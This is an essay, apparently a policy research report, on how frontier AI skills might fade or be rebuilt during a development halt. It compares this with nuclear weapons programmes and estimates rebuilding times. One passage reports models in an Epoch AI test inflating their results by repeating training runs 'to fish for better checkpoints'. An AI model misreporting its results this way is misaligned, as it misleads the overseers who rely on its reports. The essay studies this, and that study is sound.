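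The Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the American atomic bomb than the United States took to develop it. If documents were enough, the copy should have been much faster, because the Soviets had a detailed diagram of the Nagasaki bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for them. According to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on a history of the hydrogen bomb, a Soviet physicist also found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in the intelligence service's safes.

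| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | Earlier design knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's documents |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Los Alamos veterans, including Fuchs |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet papers, shredded but legible |

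The British veterans knew what the finished bomb should look like, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. In 1944 planners expected all of Britain's atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it employed more than 5,000, including over 1,000 who worked on the weapon.

As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, these dates do not show how hard the bomb was to design, because each country also had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually took far more money and labour. They also report that the first bomb each newcomer tested seems to have worked, which would be surprising if the skill were very hard to learn without a teacher. Three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had.

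### Does tacit knowledge need personal contact?

The sociologist Harry Collins found good evidence that written instructions may not be enough to pass on a skill. In the early 1970s, British laboratories were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. Its Canadian developers had published brief details in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reported that no laboratory got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had built one. Talking to someone who only knew about the laser was not enough.

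He gives an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor, a heavy component that stores electric charge, on the bench. This made its lead to the top electrode too long to carry the sudden surge of current that the laser needs. Visitors to a working laser had seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame. The missing advice was as simple as the advice to wear gloves in Iran's centrifuge workshop.

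Gaps in tacit knowledge can last for decades. Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes the delay partly to missing tacit knowledge.

But the bomb programmes show that trial and error can replace personal contact. The Soviet, French and Chinese teams built bombs with little or no contact with earlier designers. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, points out that the British had Fuchs himself, while the Soviets had his documents. The British still took a year longer, but they had fewer resources and had to compete with other government projects for skilled staff. The comparison therefore doesn't show that documents are better than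 people, but lack of contact was evidently not the main obstacle. Dennis concludes that a shortage of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failures, but probably does not stop it.

Manufacturers can also build a skill into equipment. When biologists began using the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. But equipment was not enough for Iraq's nuclear programme, which bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras abroad and still had no finished bomb design by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people, along with an Israeli air raid that disabled Iraq's reactor in 1981.

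### Three physicists and the open literature

In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory began testing whether physicists with no knowledge of weapons could design an atomic bomb from published sources. It called this the Nth Country Experiment, because officials wondered which "Nth" country would be next to get the bomb. The laboratory recruited two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and Robert Selden joined them the next year. According to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank 1967), they spent three person-years on the work over two and a half years.

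They could ask for calculations and experimental results only in writing, because the organisers feared that a facial expression might reveal whether the designers were on the right track. The designers chose a plutonium implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler uranium gun, which they said they could have designed much sooner. National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, quotes Dobson recalling that the organisers eventually told the designers their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its yield would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

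This is strong evidence that a few capable people can recover a lost design if the general scientific literature survives. Unlike the Los Alamos physicists, though, these three knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They also never built the device, and building caused most of the practical trouble in the national programmes. Frank, who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, because these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Experienced weapons staff answered the three physicists' written questions, so the answers may have been more reliable than a new country's first experiments would be.

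The designers' account also shows how hard it is for beginners to judge their own progress. Late in 1965 they thought they could finish in a month or two, but they needed another year. They later wrote that they would have submitted their earlier, cruder design if they had known how long the rest would take.

### What happens to knowledge when practice stops?

In reply to the uninvention argument, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialities and changes form when practice changes. If he is right, an end to testing changes that knowledge as well as causing some of it to be lost. After the last American test in 1992, the laboratories relied more on simulations and experiments without a nuclear explosion. Many of the specialities are also used outside nuclear weapons work, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede. Reactor engineers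 study how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium, and makers of anti-tank weapons shape explosive blasts.

Yet the new form of knowledge may be worse than the old, and the people who have it may not notice. During a three-year pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958, some senior American designers left and their younger colleagues came to trust the simulations more. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons, a surprise similar to the later one with Fogbank.

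Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that lasting disarmament requires dismantling the whole system that produces nuclear weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions and the beliefs that make the weapons seem legitimate. Governments keep that system going by funding it, training recruits, refurbishing warheads and persuading politicians that it is needed. A country that only takes its warheads apart can easily reverse the decision. Closing the factories makes reversal harder, and giving up civil nuclear power would make it harder still. But Ritchie accepts that a state willing to make any sacrifice could probably rebuild its weapons even then.

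So the loss of skills would mainly cause a delay. For AI, the length of the delay depends on how quickly new engineers could learn the work without the old ones.

### What people learn by training models

In some large training runs, the loss suddenly jumps. This happened about twenty times when Google trained its PaLM model in 2022. The engineers went back to a saved state roughly 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when training started from a different saved state, so bad data alone didn't explain the problem. The remedy worked even though the team didn't fully understand the fault, and like the advice to keep the laser's lead short, it can be written down in a sentence or two.

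Other faults give no such obvious sign. Hugging Face's engineers restarted training their small model because it was doing worse than an even smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The cause was a mistake in how the software set random starting weights when it split the model across several chips. The team's preliminary experiments had not split the model, so they did not reveal the mistake. Finding it took someone who knew roughly how good the model should have been by then and which parts of the system to suspect.

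Researchers also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold at larger scale. The error in Kaplan's scaling rule shows that experts can get this wrong. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues made some of this judgment explicit by publishing a method for finding good settings on a small model and transferring them to a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the large run. Researchers using the method still have to judge which new ideas deserve a large run.

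Keeping many chips working together used to take a lot of manual work. When Meta's engineers trained OPT-175B, a language model released in 2022, on 992 chips, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. Two years later, the much larger Llama 3 run needed hardly any manual work of this kind. Engineers had automated much of it with software, as the makers of DNA-copying machines had done with lab work.

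### Logbooks and saved states

Meta published the OPT team's logbook of more than 100 pages, in which the engineers on duty noted crashes, guesses about the cause and changes to the learning rate, including some that did not help. BigScience, an international research project, published a similar chronicle of its BLOOM model the same year. Both are much closer than an ordinary research paper to what an apprentice sees. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, goes further by announcing its experiments in advance and publishing the failures.

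Checkpoints, which are saved states of a model, let people practice in a way that bomb designers never could. If a project has saved the full state of a training run shortly before a failure, a student can resume from that point, try a remedy, and start again if it doesn't work. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models in 2023 with 154 checkpoints each, along with the code and data needed to reproduce the training. The Olmo 3 team also published checkpoints from different stages of training.

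But these records come mostly from models well below the frontier. The companies with the largest runs keep their logs private, and open projects have documented large-scale reinforcement learning less thoroughly than the main stage of training. Even in a candid logbook, experienced engineers don't record every explanation they dismissed at a glance.

### Faster feedback than a bomb test

A nuclear test gave designers a few measurements of an explosion that destroyed the nearest instruments. They could see the overall result but often not what had happened inside it, and several different models might fit the same data. AI training software reports the loss at every step and can record the state of any part of the network, so a beginner may learn within minutes that a setting is bad. Some mistakes take much longer to appear, as the Hugging Face restart showed, and a low loss does not guarantee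 that the finished model will be useful.

Trials are also far cheaper. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a program that takes a small chatbot through all the main stages of training on eight chips in about four hours, for around $100. A learner could repeat this 27,500 times for the cost of the Olmo 3 run. But practice at that scale would not reproduce the network fault that the Apertus engineers found on 256 machines. Experience of very large runs is therefore the part of the skill most easily lost, since only a few organisations can afford to provide it.

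How much these skills would fade during a halt depends on what the halt allows. If companies could still run existing models for the public, their staff would keep diagnosing broken chips and overloaded networks, much as nuclear power stations keep some weapons-related skills in use. But nobody would practise rescuing an unstable frontier training run. The field is young, so an engineer who was 30 when a halt began would be only 50 after twenty years. Engineers like this would be out of practice, and some of their knowledge would be about obsolete equipment, but they could still teach. After forty years, newcomers would probably have to learn mainly from records and small experiments, unless AI models could teach them.

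### Moving skilled people and holding them back

Thousands of people have probably helped to train a frontier model. Nobody has counted them, but Meta's paper on Llama 3 alone names more than 500 contributors.

When such people change employers, they take their experience with them. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind, two of whom had worked on Meta's first Llama model, founded the French company Mistral AI in 2023. It released its first language model about five months later, in September. Dennis describes a similar case from the 1930s, when the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron (an early particle accelerator) in Washington. The Berkeley laboratory that invented the cyclotron had published many papers on it, but Tuve still hired one of the laboratory's graduates.

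Carrigan found that almost every state with a successful nuclear programme had sent its own people to learn abroad instead of recruiting foreigners. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at the Argonne laboratory in the United States, and one later led his country's Atomic Energy Board. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while American programmes concentrated on stopping Russian weapons scientists from leaving. A government that watched only for departing AI engineers could similarly overlook foreign researchers who came to learn and went home.

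Employers can slow the spread of skill with non-compete clauses, which bar staff from joining a rival for a time. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most of them. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to such clauses for up to a year while continuing to pay them. A secret method may lose much of its value in a year, but a delay of that length makes little difference to a restraint meant to last for decades.

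Secrecy rules can last longer. Under American law, information about nuclear weapons design is "born classified", so whatever the Nth Country physicists worked out from library books was secret as soon as they wrote it down. A similar rule for AI could stop engineers from publishing logbooks or explaining their methods to new colleagues who lack clearance. Much more is already public about AI than about nuclear weapons design, but fewer people would know whatever the rule did keep secret, so that knowledge would be easier to lose.

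Governments can also restrict travel. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. This limits recruitment and chance conversations, but an AI engineer can still show a distant colleague a failing run on a shared screen, while the feel of a machine tool is harder to teach remotely.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Carrigan reports that these programmes progressed slowly, but that the feared mass exodus to hostile states never happened. Governments enforcing an AI halt could offer engineers similar work. But the jobs that best suited them, such as running existing models on large clusters, would keep them practising many of the same skills.

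## Can AI models preserve the skills that people lose?

Training a weapons designer at Los Alamos could take ten years, and any skill the designer had not passed on by retirement was lost. AI engineering may avoid this problem because AI models now do much of the work. A model's skill is stored in its weights, and anyone who has the weights file can copy it in minutes. Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable", unlike the researchers they may replace. People's skills fade without practice, but if a model can do what its engineers did, those skills could become one of the easiest ingredients of frontier AI to preserve.

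MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that people could gain tacit knowledge only through practice or personal contact, and did not allow for this possibility. A model also learns partly by practice, when reinforcement learning rewards its successful attempts at a task. The resulting skill is still tacit, because nobody can simply read it off the weights, but copying the weights file copies the skill exactly.

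### How much of the work do models do?

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic also credited Claude with leading about a quarter of its research and development.

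The experience that lets an engineer track down an obscure fault in a large training run seemed more at risk than the ability to write code, and harder to replace. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks a person would have needed two or three days. The example comes from the company that sells Claude, but it closely resembles the network fault that the Apertus engineers found partly because they remembered an earlier one.

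Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Since METR assigned the models at random, the newer model probably accounts for most of the difference.

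People still supply part of the skill. METR examined how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

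Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives a rough idea of what a doubling could mean. If models do a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With half the work going a hundred times faster, the result is 1.98. A twofold gain is therefore compatible with models being extremely good at half of the job and no help with the other half, which would include waiting for experiments to finish as well as human judgment.

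### Inventing a method and repeating one

Models do much worse at producing new research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model got 3,000 chip-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

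Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, a practice Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since SDPO is a human idea that worked and most human ideas don't. But a person whose idea had failed would ideally have reported the failure instead of inflating the results.

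*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the papers they produced. According to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for paid use of AI models.

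Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the researchers acknowledge that they were already known as sceptics about rapid AI progress. But a larger test in other sciences had a similar result. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents made 135 submissions on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and none met all three conditions for success. Newer models also fall short on office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including these two, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

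Some AI agents have done original research well. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Their result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. In August, Anthropic reported that agents had found training methods that scored better on safety tests than experienced researchers' ideas, and that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

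In both of Anthropic's experiments, people had chosen the problem and how to score the answers. Agents are much weaker without such a score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This weakness matters less for recovering lost know-how than for advancing the frontier, because the original researchers already decided which question was worth asking. People trying to recover a method also usually have a paper, some code or an old model to compare with their own attempt. If a paper gives the score its method reached, an agent can keep trying until it matches that score.

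Models have improved quickly on tasks like these. In CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic says models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and close to 100 percent fifteen months later. The company also asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

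These tests start with working code, so they measure the ability to maintain an archive more than the ability to fill gaps in it. Maxim AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a test that is closer to rebuilding a lost skill. An agent gets a model that has been through only the main stage of training, and has ten hours on one H100 to post-train it, with no starter code or data. Such models score 7.5 percent before post-training, and versions that human teams finished score 51.1 percent. Getting to about 30 percent is fairly easy, because it mostly means teaching the model to answer in the right format. None of the agents independently found the methods needed to close the rest of the gap. The human teams presumably had far more than ten hours and one chip, and newer agents may do better.

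GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later than the other two models in Epoch AI's test and had probably read the SDPO paper during training. Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result, so even a written method was not enough to reproduce it. Human researchers often fail at this too, as Raff did with more than a third of the papers he tried to reproduce.

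The inflated reports could be a bigger problem after a long halt than they are now. Epoch AI's staff caught them because they read the models' records and knew what a useless method looks like. A society that had lost its engineers would have fewer people who could do that. It could still rerun a claimed success several times with different random starting weights, which would expose a lucky result but not a subtler mistake.

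### Who holds the right file?

Closed models get the best results in these tests, so the highest level of this skill could disappear if a few companies deleted their models.

Open models are probably around half a year behind closed ones, so they should soon have most of the engineering ability that closed models showed in the spring of 2026. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall it. Some developers are aiming at this ability directly. In August a Chinese company and Tsinghua University released an open model with 35 billion weights for AI research, according to Sina's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B AI4AI模型* (2026). The same month, SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026) reported a startup's claim that its agent, built on a model with 27 billion weights, was better at replicating scientific papers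 than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is weak evidence because it is about the company's own product, but it suggests that the skill may not require the very largest models.

Copying a model's weights would not preserve all of its skill. At Anthropic, Claude works with the company's private code, past experiments and staff who correct it, and none of these are in the weights. The harness, the software around the model, is easier to replace, as a developer showed by using an AI tool to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight. The model's outdated knowledge would matter little to someone who had stored chips and software from the same year, but anyone with newer chips would have to give it the manuals for them.

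### Do people stop learning what they delegate?

People who can hand a job to an AI model have less reason to learn it. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a theoretical model of this by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. An engineer who works out how to fix a rare bug may also post the solution for others. If an AI system fixes the bug, the engineer learns less and posts nothing. Shared knowledge needs constant renewal, and the less of it there is, the less people gain from learning more. Once it falls below a certain level, people therefore learn less, which reduces shared knowledge further. More accurate AI can make this worse, because it gives people even less reason to study.

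The economists' model also includes forces that counteract the loss of knowledge. Required professional training keeps people learning, and large, well-connected communities spread what their members learn, much as in Henrich's account of Tasmania. AI systems may also add useful knowledge. The summary gives only suggestive evidence that collective knowledge is already declining, such as falling activity on Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow. People may be getting the same answers elsewhere, so this doesn't show that they know less.

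Studies of individuals give more direct evidence. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people would need in a recovery. But participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code. The trial tested how well people learned a new skill over a short period, so it can't show how fast experienced engineers lose the skills they have.

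A 2025 study looked at experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that helps to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without it afterward. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

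At Anthropic, one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior technical jobs make up a smaller share of the company's hiring than before, and that managers now put more weight on judgment and independence relative to technical expertise. Those priorities make sense for a company where, by August, AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. But engineers usually develop judgment by doing junior work, and it is unclear how the next generation will develop it.

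If a halt left existing models in use, people would probably keep delegating work to them, and human skill could fade well before the last experienced engineers retired. The models would then hold a larger share of the remaining skill, so losing access to them would do more damage.

### What the stored skill needs to run

A human engineer can maintain a skill with a textbook and an ordinary computer, but a model with a trillion weights needs sixteen H100 chips to run. A model with 35 billion weights at two bytes each needs only one H100, and at half a byte per weight it would fit on a good gaming computer.

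Testing the model's ideas takes more hardware than running the model. Epoch AI allowed each model 3,000 chip-hours for one modest research project, which is about sixteen days on eight chips.

Even a badly depleted stock of chips could support many artificial engineers. After twenty years with no new chips and 9 percent failing each year, one percent of the remaining chips could still run around 4,200 copies of a trillion-weight model, each able to handle many conversations at once. For comparison, Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research today.

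The outlook is worse if chips fail faster as they age. If the annual loss began at 3 percent and rose by a percentage point every year, only about 1,000 H100-equivalents would be left in the world after forty years. That would be enough to run some sixty copies, if anyone could collect the chips. Smaller models could still run on ordinary computers, though much more slowly.

Making replacement chips is also the skill models are least likely to have learned. Claude learned to program well from vast amounts of public code and from tasks that a program can check within minutes. Chipmakers keep the comparable records of their work secret, so a model could explain in general how a chip factory works but probably not how to get a good yield from a particular one.

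## If some layers were lost or withheld, how quickly could the others rebuild frontier AI?

We can measure the effect of losing a layer by rebuilding time, the time from a decision to resume until developers have trained a new model at least as capable as the best one that existed when the loss or halt began. An old model that survived doesn't count, though developers could use it to help train the new one.

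Nuclear policy has a similar measure called breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, to give other governments time to notice and respond. Breakout time leaves out the work of turning the material into a weapon, whereas rebuilding time covers everything up to the finished model, which makes it harder to estimate. Both can be compared with the time needed to detect a violation and agree on a response. If inspectors need a year for that, a rebuilding time of six months is too short.

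### How long does a compute cap last?

The simplest case is a cap on the compute that any developer may use. Suppose a capability needs R times as much compute as the cap allows, and better methods and data reduce the requirement by a factor g every year. After t years the capability needs R/gᵗ times the cap. The cap stops binding when that ratio falls to one, so gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / ln g

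| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Wait if R = 100 | Wait if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years | 17 years |
| 1.1 | 48 years | 72 years |

Making the cap ten times stricter lengthens the wait by half. Slowing the yearly gain from 1.5 to 1.1 more than quadruples it.

Nobody knows g precisely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes g about 2.8. Their 90 percent confidence interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months. A hundredfold reduction takes 6.6 halvings, so it would take 4.4 years at the central estimate and from 13 months to 12 years across the interval. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses that g is about 10 once post-training is included, with an 80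 percent range of 2 to 50. If g is 10, the cap would last two years.

Experiments with small models give much lower figures. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models with different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they made training 1.57 times more efficient each year, which would make a hundredfold cap last ten years. But most of the later datasets were better selections from the same web crawls, and there is a limit to how much better selection can get. If only the recipes improved, making training 1.24 times more efficient each year, the cap would last 21 years.

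The lower figures are probably a better guide to progress under a cap, because a cap keeps developers at small scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains grow with compute. They also show how a rising budget can look like progress in methods. If researchers train the same modern transformer design with more compute every year, its advantage over an old LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year without any new invention, while its advantage over a simpler transformer stays the same. A cap would end this kind of progress at once. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year while researchers were measuring g, so those measurements are likely to be too high for a period of fixed budgets, and the true wait could be longer than the formula gives.

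How much longer is disputed, because research that uses little compute sometimes produces methods that frontier models use. Contestants trying to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible invented Muon, a better way of adjusting a model's weights during training. According to METR (2026), the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. This fits Barnett's finding that a tight compute cap would still have allowed about half of the innovations he studied.

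The formula also assumes developers start from scratch. If they can train on an existing model's answers, they may need far less compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher model's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A similar reduction would lower R from 100 to 3, and at g = 1.5 the cap would then last less than three years. However, DistilBERT was a small model for fairly simple language tasks, so the reduction might not carry over to frontier models.

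Finally, a limit on spending is weaker than a limit on operations, because chips get cheaper. If a dollar buys h times as much compute each year, the wait becomes

t = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

At the value of 1.3 that Barnett uses for h, the 48-year wait in the table shrinks to 13 years.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is the best-documented example of such savings. Andrej Karpathy keeps a public record of how long his training program, nanochat, takes to match GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The costs in the table are for renting chips.

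| Date | Hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 2024 | Eight H100s | About 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | Eight H100s | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | Eight H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | Eight H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 14 March 2026 | Eight H100s | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The 2024 figure is for an earlier program by Karpathy. Willison (2025) reported the 12-hour run, and the next two records come from the project's page, *nanochat*. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* and RepoPilot both give the latest time. A run of that length costs about $40 at the $24 an hour that Karpathy assumes for eight H100s. The cost fell about 1,100-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.7 a year.

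In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not say how much each contributed. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach tried to separate these contributions for 2019 to 2024. He attributed a factor of about 10 to cheaper computation and about 3 to better data and training practice, partly because OpenAI had run the same text through GPT-2 many times. That left a little more than a factor of 2 for software that makes fuller use of the chips.

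These shares are rough. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes through the data could be wrong by a factor of four, so the software share might be negligible or quite large. The chip figure also compares advertised peak speeds, and Nvidia's number for the H100 applies only if the chip can skip many zeros or use less precise arithmetic. The real gain from chips may therefore have been closer to fivefold, which would double the share left for software.

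After 2024 the hardware stayed the same and its hourly price fell only slightly, so nearly all of the further 17-fold saving came from methods, software and data. Karpathy's *Leaderboard* explains several steps. Less precise arithmetic cut training time by 4 percent. Processing more text before each weight update saved another 5 percent, but only on the larger model, because the old setting had been chosen for a smaller one. The largest single saving in 2026, about 27 percent, came with a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, after Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success. AI agents then found a set of improvements by themselves on a 12-layer model. These changes also worked on the 24-layer model and cut its training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

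Without the tenfold gain from chips, the cost would have fallen about 110-fold in seven years, or a g of about 2. Progress at that rate would help anyone trying to get around a cap, but GPT-2 was an easy target because it is tiny by current standards and the contestants knew exactly which score to beat. The score is also noisy. When Karpathy repeated the 2.02-hour run seven times, three of the models scored below GPT-2, although the average was just above it.

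The contestants could also borrow from research elsewhere, which a halt might end. METR examined the related contest that produced Muon. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6. Invention alone gave a g of about 1.3, and at that rate a hundredfold gain would take 18 years. A paid research team would probably invent more than the contestants did, but the team would soon have little left to borrow if the rest of the field stopped publishing.

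### Removing one layer at a time

Suppose one layer disappeared tomorrow, everything else survived, and a rich government or company was free to rebuild. Even with nothing missing, preparing and training a new frontier model would probably take three to six months.

If everyone who had worked on a frontier model were gone, the slowest step would be learning to manage very large training runs. The replacements would have the code, the companies' records and AI models to help them. Recent contests suggest that the AI models' help would be substantial but limited. Agents tested by Prime Intellect made about 10,000 training runs and reached a target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. They were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled beyond that. In the contest that METR examined, an automated system described in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated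 AI Research* cut the record time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. METR (2026) cautions that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes.

Newcomers might need up to a year of study, then three or four practice runs of increasing size, each taking three to six months. In total, they might take **one to three years**. The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment took two and a half years to design a nuclear bomb. They had no AI models to help them, but they also didn't have to build anything.

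The loss of the chips would matter much less if their factories survived. At the rate Nvidia is expected to produce chips in 2026, three weeks of output would exceed the capacity of the world's largest data centre. Making the chips takes several months, and so does installing them, so a new model might be ready in one to two years.

If the factories that make AI chips disappeared too, the slowest step would be building new ones and getting them to produce a high share of working chips. TSMC took about four and a half years to bring its first Arizona plant into volume production, with its own engineers and established suppliers. Rebuilders could start sooner by using an older process and accepting slower chips, as Huawei does. Rebuilding would plausibly take **three to eight years** if the makers of chipmaking equipment survived. If the world also lost the ability to make EUV machines, catching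 up with today's best chips could take well over a decade, though older equipment might produce enough chips for a frontier model before then.

Private data would be easier to replace. Rebuilders could download public text again, so the slowest step would be hiring experts and building task environments hard enough to teach a strong model something. The industry that does this work is only a few years old, so replacing the data would probably take **one to three years**. Records of how people do a wide range of jobs could take longer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. This is a forecast, but rebuilders would also have a more modest goal, because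 they would only need to recover what today's models can do.

If the closed weights vanished, their developers would still have their data, code, chips and staff, and training would be the slowest step. They could also use the best open models to help. Rebuilding should take **three to nine months**, with the upper end allowing for a failed training run.

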